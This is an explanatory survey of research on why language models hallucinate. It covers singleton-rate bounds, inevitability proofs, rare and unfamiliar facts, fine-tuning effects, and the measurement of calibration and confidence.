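The singleton rate appears because of a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating the chance that the next item in a sample will be new. Suppose ten training examples give birthdays. Einstein's appears five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. If you set aside one example at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that its fact is missing from the other nine, because only the two singletons have no duplicates. The singleton rate is therefore a good estimate of how often the next birthday will be missing from the data.

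The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then treats answers that never appeared in the training data as if they were chosen after training, since the trained model can't depend on them. The classifier's labels are already fixed by then, and on average it gets half of the test wrong for these questions. The lower bound doubles this error rate, so it includes the whole probability of meeting an unseen fact.

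For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, a negligible $\delta$ and a million examples, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 11.8%, so the lower bound is about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. It memorizes every answer in the data and, on the remaining questions, either abstains or guesses uniformly. The last column of the table gives an upper bound on this model's error rate, which also holds with 99% probability.

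| Training examples | Lower bound for any calibrated model | Upper bound for the memorizing model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | None (the formula is negative) | 24% |
| 1 million | 8% | 21% |
| 100 million | 18% | 20% |

Kalai and colleagues describe this case as one in which 20% of birthday facts appear once, but that wording is loose, because the singleton rate is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of examples. In the ten-example case, two of the four facts appear once, so the rate is 20% even though half of the facts are singletons. The error rate is likewise a share of responses, assuming each question is asked as often as it appears in the training data. People who mostly ask about obscure individuals would see more errors.

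A model can still produce false statements when its training text includes "I don't know." Suppose 30% of the texts that raise an obscure person's birthday say the date is unknown. A calibrated model will then write "I don't know" 30% of the time and supply a date the other 70%. The abstentions in the text reflect what its writers didn't know, which has little to do with what the model failed to learn.

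### Testing the relationship

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. The slope is less than one, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose.

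The bigram result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the increase may come from the model mixing up films. A bigram model can join the first half of one film's record to the second half of another's, and a dataset with more singletons also has more distinct films to mix up.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when the rate was lower. They also raised miscalibration on purpose by repeating some training examples. In the smaller T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. This fits the theory, in which a model can hallucinate less only if it is less calibrated or has more information. However, the same late repetition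 increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, which improved by 8–10% when the repetition came early.

The experiments support the direction of the effect but don't confirm its size, which varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns chose not to estimate it. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the journal lists Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem, as the paper's reviewers.

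### Errors that singletons do not explain

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton theorem explains them poorly. A paper's title usually appears on its author's website, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers, because authors want people to find their work. The singleton rate should therefore be low and the theorem's lower bound close to zero.

Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to poor models. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would, so it can fail the "Is it valid?" test even on facts it has seen many times. Kalai and Vempala had suggested limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model must store a great deal besides titles. This explanation is consistent with the general bound, which holds whatever causes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, but it is much less informative than the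 singleton theorem because it doesn't predict which references a model will get wrong. The errors may also occur because the relevant fact is rarer than the title. A lawyer usually wants a case that supports a narrow point, and the training text may link the case to that point only once even if it names the case often.

A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, shows how a poor model causes errors. The valid endings for "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" are "her mind" and "his mind", respectively. Both prompts end in "out of", so the trigram model must treat them identically. If it writes "her mind" with probability $q$ and "his mind" otherwise, it errs with probability $1-q$ on the first prompt and $q$ on the second. The average error rate over the two prompts is 1/2 for every $q$, and more training text won't lower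 it.

Letter counting is a more recent example. In May 2025, OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" each time. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with answers as high as 6 and 7. One difficulty is that models receive tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as OpenAI's preprint assumes, the data were probably not the main problem.

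Models also copy errors from their training text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The theorems assume that the text contains no errors, so copied errors would normally add to the rate. Whether they count as hallucinations depends on the definition, as with the mistaken claim about Ada Finch. Post-training reduces some of these errors.

Faithfulness errors also need a separate explanation. Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical reason for a model to add unsupported claims to a summary, since the source is available and a program could in principle check the summary against it. The singleton theorem doesn't explain these errors because it is about missing information.

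### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala explicitly deny that all language models must hallucinate, though their paper's title is easily misread as claiming this. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) do make that claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a world in which every input has exactly one correct output, given by a function $f$. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

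Their proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list the models as $h_0,h_1,h_2,\dots$, with a separate entry for each stage of training, and the inputs as $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$. They then define $f$ so that $f(s_0)$ differs from $h_0(s_0)$, $f(s_1)$ differs from $h_1(s_1)$, and so on, which means every model on the list gets at least one input wrong. A similar construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

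This proof is correct, but it has little bearing on chatbots. The function $f$ is constructed only to differ from the models, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often users would ask questions that the models answer wrongly. Even infinitely many such inputs can have a tiny total probability. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this reply, and *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes that paper's condition for making hallucinations negligible as training data of sufficient quality and quantity.

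The theorem also doesn't allow for abstention, because only $f(s)$ counts as correct. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their result for all computable models doesn't apply to systems that get information about $f$ from outside, for example from a database. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat the inevitability claim and add a proof based on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve for every case. But their proof allows the model only two outputs, 0 and 1, so it rules out "I don't know" by assumption.

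*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that an algorithm can learn to generate new valid strings from examples alone. In the paper's setting, an adversary picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a countable list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After some finite point, the algorithm produces only new and valid strings. On its own, this result is evidence against the claim that hallucination is inevitable, although people sometimes cite the paper to support that claim.

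Avoiding invalid output is harder when a generator must also produce varied output. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for most of the interesting collections of languages, no generator that works token by token can, as the number of examples grows, both avoid invalid strings and remain able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen.

Suppose, for example, that all even numbers are valid, and that either all odd numbers are valid or only those up to some unknown limit. A generator that produces only even numbers is always right but misses the valid odd numbers. One that tries a new odd number may exceed the limit, and no finite list of valid examples can rule that out. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for every countable collection, examples of invalid strings make it possible to avoid invalid strings and still cover all the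 valid ones. This suggests that feedback on wrong answers in post-training could help models achieve both goals, which more correct text alone cannot do.

Their condition on variety is very demanding, however, and an assistant doesn't need to be able to produce every true sentence. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows some errors and some missing strings, and proves that for every combination of the two there is a collection of languages for which no stricter combination is possible. It is still an open question when an algorithm can gain variety by accepting more errors.

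The simplest counterexample to all the claims that hallucination is inevitable is a program that OpenAI's preprint describes. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and writes "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program never hallucinates, so the preprint concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. The counterexample is valid, but the program would be of little use as an assistant because it can answer so few kinds of questions.

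Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, return to Kalai and Vempala's original setting and prove that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. They also prove that more data alone can't eliminate the problem. But they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the data. That is reasonable for facts like birthdays, but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned addition can get a new sum right.

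Abstaining to avoid errors can also mean leaving answerable questions unanswered, which the counterexample doesn't show. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a program that must always reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to questions in a formal theory of arithmetic. No such program can say "yes" to every statement with a proof and "no" to every statement with a disproof. It could search for a proof or a disproof, but some statements have neither, and the program can't always tell when to stop searching. It can therefore avoid all errors only by abstaining on some questions that do have an answer. The theorem is about the worst case and gives no rate, so it doesn't show that a model must abstain on many everyday questions it could have answered correctly. How often that happens depends on how well the model can tell which of its answers are likely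 to be right.

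## Rare facts and unfamiliar inputs

People often give a model inputs that its training data did not prepare it for. A text may be from an unfamiliar field or in an unfamiliar style. A question may name an obscure person, concern something that changed after training, use a language with little text online, or assume that something exists when it doesn't. These are all forms of distribution shift, but the resulting errors differ, and the evidence about their causes is much stronger for some than for others.

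### Translation outside the training domain

Researchers first measured the link between unfamiliar input and hallucination in machine translation. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences, then tested it on software text, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. The system translated the German for "But be subtle about it" into a fluent but unrelated medical sentence, "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

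One of the researchers rated 100 translations from each domain without knowing which system had produced them. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the source's content. The rate was 35% outside the medical domain and 2% within it. Human translations, mixed in as a check, were also rated as hallucinations 2% of the time, so the medical figure may be mostly noise in the ratings. An older statistical system, trained on the same data, hallucinated in only 4% of its translations outside the domain. The two systems had almost the same average BLEU score outside the domain (11.7 and 11.8), which measures overlap with a human translation, but the older system tended to produce broken English when it failed, which a reader can spot.

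Müller and colleagues attribute the difference to how the systems work. A neural translator is a language model for English that also receives the German sentence, and nothing forces it to account for every part of that sentence. If the sentence is unlike anything in training, the system can in effect ignore it and write likely English, which for this system is medical English.

The same system was tested on both kinds of input, so this is a controlled comparison, but the domains also differed in difficulty. Even a system trained on all five domains scored only 15.9 BLEU on the Koran and 18.5 on subtitles, compared with 61.4 on medical text. Müller and colleagues conclude that the other domains are not inherently harder, but their figures clearly support this only for law.

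### Exposure bias

A second study asked why a translator doesn't return to the source after a bad start. In standard training, the system minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the source sentence, $y_t$ is the next word and $y_{<t}$ is the preceding part of a human translation. In use, $y_{<t}$ is the system's own output, which may already be wrong. This gap between training and use is called exposure bias.

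Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the medical experiment and then trained the system further on its own translations. Their method, minimum risk training, samples several translations $\tilde y$ of each sentence and minimizes the expected loss

$$\sum_{\tilde y} p(\tilde y\mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde y,y),$$

where $\Delta$ is larger the more a translation differs from the human one. Outside the medical domain, hallucinations fell from 33% to 26% in one setup and from 35% to 29% in another.

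They also compared the probabilities of correct translations with those of random medical sentences of the same length. The standard system gave the first few words of the correct translation a higher probability, but gave the later words of both about the same probability. A translation that started wrong was therefore penalized little for the words that followed. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the probabilities of correct translations and random sentences.

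Wang and Sennrich changed the training method and kept the data fixed, so their result is good evidence that exposure bias contributes to hallucination. But the new method also optimizes a score for the whole sentence, so it may have reduced hallucination in other ways too. Most of the hallucinations remained with the new method.

### Rare people, places and things

The obvious way to measure how unfamiliar a fact is to a model is to count how often the training text mentions it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer (for example, Dante and Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

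This correlation could arise because rare facts make harder questions, but people who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model after deleting the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the training data. The model's accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents. The documents therefore probably caused the accuracy, at least for common facts.

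*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used Wikipedia page views as an easier way to measure popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects in its PopQA benchmark, a GPT-3 model got 19% right and a far smaller model got 15%. Larger models were better mainly on popular subjects. These results are also correlations, and they depend on the type of question. Popularity made little difference to accuracy on questions about which country something is in, perhaps because a model can often guess the country from the name.

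Newer models know much more, but obscure subjects still cause errors. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The table shows the share of claims in GPT-5's English answers that the subject's Wikipedia page supported.

| Subject | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
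|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 50% |
| Disasters | 88% | 63% |
| Cars | 77% | 63% |

GPT-5 made about 30 claims about a famous river and 27 about an obscure one, though it had fewer correct facts to give about the obscure one. Some of this difference may come from the checking, since pages on obscure subjects are often short and leave out true claims. River lengths are a cleaner test. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for the most viewed rivers and 99 km for the least viewed, even though the least viewed rivers are generally shorter.

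A model can also respond to an obscure subject by writing less. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 39% of the reference facts about the most popular subjects and 24% about the least popular, but its precision fell only from 79% to 76%. Rarity mostly caused omissions here. The tests are too different to show that GPT-5.4 handles obscure subjects better than GPT-5. The effect of popularity also varied between models.

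*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, to phrases in clinical text. A concept's frequency had almost no correlation with its rate of hallucinated codes (−0.04), explaining less than 0.2% of the variation. But the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a diagnosis can be common in hospitals while its code number is rare in training text. Kandpal and colleagues had a similar problem when they counted documents containing the question's subject and documents containing the answer separately. When fewer than five documents contained both, neither count predicted accuracy.

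### Why an unknown name doesn't produce an "I don't know"

A controlled experiment suggests why models give specific answers about people they have no information on. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birthplace and employer. The models first learned how common each answer was across the whole population, and their predictions about any one person were suitably vague. After a plateau, they began to learn facts about individuals and immediately became overconfident about people who had never appeared in training.

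Learning to connect names with facts therefore seems to lead to hallucination. The model learns a general way to get from a name to a birthplace, which also produces an answer for a name it has never seen. The main models had only 44 million parameters outside their word tables and had no post-training, which could teach a model to abstain.

### Questions with false premises

Things that don't exist are the extreme case of rare things. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 terms and names for nonexistent things by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models either whether the thing exists or for a detail about it, such as its date. When asked where the nonexistent "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York.

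Jung and Gonen count every response that doesn't abstain as a hallucination. These are the rates for a sample of about 1,000 invented terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where is it from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |

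The terms are the same in each column, so the wording of the question must cause the differences. Most models can reject a nonexistent term when asked about it directly, but often accept it when the question assumes it exists. Other factors also matter, since Llama 3.1 8B was much more likely to accept that a term exists than to invent a date for it, and it also tended to abstain on questions about real things.

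The figures for meaning probably overstate hallucination. For example, levamisole is a drug, so a model could reasonably explain the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as a skin inflammation that the drug causes. A model could not justify an invented date in this way. However, abstentions can contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 of them by hand and found that 17% contained false information about something else.

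Across models and question types, abstention rates for questions about invented things correlated at 0.78 with those for rare real things, but at only 0.31 with those for common things. This suggests that models treat a rare name much like a nonexistent one. Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly fell with size up to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion.

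### Facts that changed after training

An outdated fact is a different problem from a rare one, because the training text may contain the old answer thousands of times. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that states the Bank of Canada's interest rate as 4.25% when the current rate is 5%. Full Fact's testers found real chatbots presenting old rules as current.

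In these cases the model typically gives the old answer in the present tense. The question is worded the same way before and after the change, so it gives no sign that the answer is out of date. Wide coverage may make the error more likely, since a model can easily recall an old interest rate that many newspapers reported. If the subject itself is new, the case is closer to Jung and Gonen's invented names, and the model may make up details. These claims rest mostly on reasoning about how models learn, and the evidence for them is much thinner than for rare subjects.

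### Languages with less training text

Models also make more errors in languages with less training text. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five open models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic, and found the highest hallucination rates in the languages with fewer resources, particularly Icelandic. The smallest model hallucinated at least once in up to 60% of its answers. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) found more hallucination in Hindi and Farsi than in Mandarin across six models, and attributes the difference to the amount of good training data. Both results are correlations, since neither study varied the amount of data.

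Hallucination is hard to compare across languages because the systems that check for it are language models too. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), models detected hallucinations best in English and worst in Hindi. Braslavski and colleagues found that 38% to 42% of GPT-5's claims in Chinese were supported, compared with 55% to 67% in English. But on Chinese translations of text that people had already rated, their method's score was about 8 points lower than the human score. They also had less Chinese Wikipedia text to check against. The real gap is probably smaller than reported, though 8 points would not explain all of it.

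More data in other languages doesn't necessarily help. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to transfer knowledge between languages, and the model beat a 70-billion-parameter one on questions about Singaporean culture in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. This result comes from changing the training rather than from observing a correlation, and it suggests that a model may have information in one language that it fails to use in another.

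Language models still hallucinate when translating languages with very little text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined their translations into English from Dinka and Kanuri, which are spoken in parts of Africa. In many cases, the models hallucinated the output for an entire set of medical conversations. Some of the output was on the right topic but unrelated to the source sentence, and some expanded on a single word. Many hallucinations had religious themes, perhaps because much of the available text in such languages is religious. The analysis was preliminary and gives no overall hallucination rate.

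### Fine-tuning on new facts

Developers can create a mismatch through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. If the examples contain facts the base model lacks, many people worry that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on a model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They classified a fact as unknown if the model gave no correct answer in 17 attempts at each of ten different prompts. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size.

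The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped early, unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. In the most extreme case, when Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on separate questions that the base model had reliably answered was 96% with early stopping and 56% after full training.

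Later work supports the effect but casts doubt on the usual explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use "hallucination" in the narrow sense of a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before. They taught a small model which countries thousands of invented places are in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the identifiers by no more than 4. Both kinds should have done similar damage if the model were just learning to answer without knowledge.

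Kaplan and colleagues explain this by interference between similar names. Suppose the model represents each subject by a vector $k$ and each answer by a vector $u$. Learning a new fact changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_{\text{new}}-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the similarity between the two subjects. Bergadena's vector is close to Milan's, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan toward Greece.

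Partly realistic names caused intermediate damage, as this account predicts. It doesn't predict the size of the effect, though, and the random identifiers still had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, compared with 0.71 for the realistic names. The model may instead have learned to guess only when a name looks like a place. The experiment makes the simple guessing explanation unlikely but doesn't rule out this version.

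In the main experiment, half of the training facts were new, and accuracy on old facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. When Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself, the fall shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts. On a more realistic set of instructions, ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy only 2.6 points below the base model's, so the loss in normal use may be modest. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

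### Errors on facts the model has stored

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that when strong models make errors on rare facts, they usually have the information stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. For example, a question in one direction is where Oasis played their first gig, and a question in the other is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

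GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but without reasoning first they failed to recall roughly 25–33%. For Gemini 3 Pro, storage differed by only 5 percentage points between the most and least popular subjects, while recall of the stored facts differed by 21. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed, but only 5–20% of those they had not stored.

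The definitions exaggerate the gap between stored and known facts, because a fact needs only one success to count as stored but four to count as known. The passage may also help a model guess. But these objections don't easily explain why reasoning helps so much more with stored facts, or why models did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from a list. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rewording a question in the same direction. The failures in their test therefore depend more on direction and context than on phrasing, unlike the semantic illusions of Kim and colleagues, which some rewording can correct.

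Models can also fail to use facts that they state correctly when asked separately. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models 2,925 questions that offered a choice between two scientists, and separate questions about the facts involved. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting chose wrongly 10% of the time, and in 53% of those cases it answered both separate questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made far fewer such errors with more reasoning, but GPT-5.2 improved only slightly.

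One proposed cause is knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent fact displaces a rarer one. A simple version predicts more errors when the wrong scientist is more famous. Every model tested made fewer errors in those cases, and GPT-5.2 at the high setting erred in 8% of them and 14% of the others. This is evidence against fame alone as the cause, but it doesn't test whether a particular well-known association can displace a less common one.

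*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on the model's associations with a subject from those that don't. For example, a model might give a politician's birthplace as the city where she made her career because it associates her with that city. In Llama 3 8B, errors based on associations made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular. This is a correlation in one small model, but it means that a warning based only on a subject's obscurity would miss some errors about famous people.

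Models can also be confident when they get a stored fact wrong, as Simhi and colleagues reported in 2025. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that a model had given a probability of at least 95%, and checked where the first token of the right answer ranked among the alternatives. It was outside the top 100 in fewer than 8.3% of cases for common facts, but for obscure facts the figure was about 35% for Mistral-7B and 19% for Qwen-8B. In small models like these, confident errors about obscure subjects are more likely than those about common subjects to reflect missing information, rather than a failure to choose an answer the model has available.

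## Confidence that does not match accuracy

If a model's confidence is low when it lacks an answer, the system can abstain or warn the user instead of making a false statement, but this safeguard fails when the model is overconfident.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 20 (50%) are right. A developer who wants at least 80% accuracy sets the system to show only answers with at least 80% confidence. The system shows the 60 answers given at 90% confidence, and 18 of them are wrong. If the model's confidence had matched its accuracy (70% and 50%), the system would have shown none of the answers.

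But calibration alone doesn't prevent errors. Without the 80% rule, the system would show all 38 wrong answers whether or not the model was calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

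### How to measure calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. The model in the example has 70% accuracy at 90% confidence and 50% accuracy at 60% confidence, so both of its points lie below the diagonal.

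Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For $n$ answers in bins $B_m$,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In the example, this is $0.6\times|0.7-0.9|+0.4\times|0.5-0.6|=0.16$. The result can change with the choice of bins, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out.

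The Brier score avoids bins. If $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. But the score also depends on accuracy, so a model can improve it just by getting more answers right.

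Neither measure directly shows how much abstaining would help, so researchers also rank the answers by confidence and plot the error rate against the share of questions answered. In the example, the error rate is 30% if the model answers only the 60 questions it is most confident about, and 38% if it answers every question. Researchers often summarize the ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and the model in the example scores about 0.60.

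The table shows three ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Error rate, all answered | Error rate, 60 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as in the example | 0.16 | 0.254 | 38% | 30% |
| 70% and 50%, matching accuracy | 0 | 0.226 | 38% | 30% |
| 62% for every answer | 0 | 0.236 | 38% | 38% on average |

Correcting the confidence removes the calibration error but doesn't change the error rates. Assigning 62% confidence to every answer also gives an ECE of zero, but doesn't help decide which questions to skip. It also gets a better Brier score than the original confidence scores, which are so inflated that assigning 50% to every answer would have scored slightly better too. A single number can be misleading, so a report on a model's confidence should include at least one measure of calibration and one of ranking.

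### Three readings of confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish between token probabilities, stated confidence such as "I am 80% sure", and behavior such as hedging or declining to answer. Users normally see only the last two.

The token probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product tends to be smaller for longer answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean, $p(y\mid x)^{1/L}$, where $L$ is the number of tokens. Both measure how likely a particular wording is. If the right answer can be worded in several ways, each wording may have a low probability, so some detection methods group answers by meaning.

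*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for the same answers from five open models on four question sets. The expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.433 for stated confidence and about 0.31 for token probabilities. The token probabilities depended heavily on the text before the answer. Their average was 0.149 after the question alone, which was usually too low. It rose to 0.732, which was always too high, after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The average ECE was almost the same in both cases.

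Token probabilities had a lower AUROC than stated confidence after the bare question (0.568 versus 0.702) but a higher one after the original prompt (0.757). In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt also changed which of the two had the lower ECE. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed. One of them, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its model probabilities. Kim and Kang didn't test closed models or models that reason before answering, so the size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain.

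Stated confidence can also be unreliable. When Kim and Kang had the models rate answers, they were on average only 5.6 percentage points more confident in correct answers than in plausible wrong ones. On trivia questions, replacing an accepted alternative form of a correct answer with the standard form raised confidence by 11.4 points. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chat models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from a user.

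The difference in calibration between stated confidence and token probabilities also depends on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and several African languages. The two measures had about the same ECE in English, but in the African languages the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. Both errors are very high, so neither measure would be a safe basis for deciding when a model should abstain in those languages.

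Hedging is harder to compare with other measures of confidence because a word like "probably" has no fixed numerical value. The amount of hedging also depends on the prompt. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the same tasks with prompts that praised either caution or competence. Praising caution produced more hedging and fewer confident errors, while praising competence produced shorter, riskier answers. The study tested only one fairly small model, but it shows that hedging can change without any change in what the model has learned. Refusals don't always reflect uncertainty either. In one test of frontier models, most refusals to identify a particular word in a well-known book were about copyright.

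### Stated confidence in recent models

That test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some ask about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others are practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. *ConfidenceBench* asked 15 models for an answer and a percentage confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Random guessing at 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models.

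These scores partly reflect accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it could have scored about 0.143 by giving a confidence of 82.7% for every answer. Its actual score is better, which means its confidence did help separate right answers from wrong ones. On the unknowable questions, the best models usually gave a confidence of 25% but were right more often, so they were underconfident.

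The same two leaders did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Scale AI publishes results for it that include a root-mean-square calibration error, which is similar to ECE but gives more weight to large gaps. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists these figures from February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50% |
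| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83% |

Mistakes in the benchmark may explain some of this error. An outside investigation suggested that about 30% of the reference answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that confidently gave the right answer to such a question would be marked wrong. But mistakes on that scale can't plausibly account for a gap as large as Llama 4 Maverick's. More likely, the models' stated confidence falls much less than their accuracy as questions get harder.

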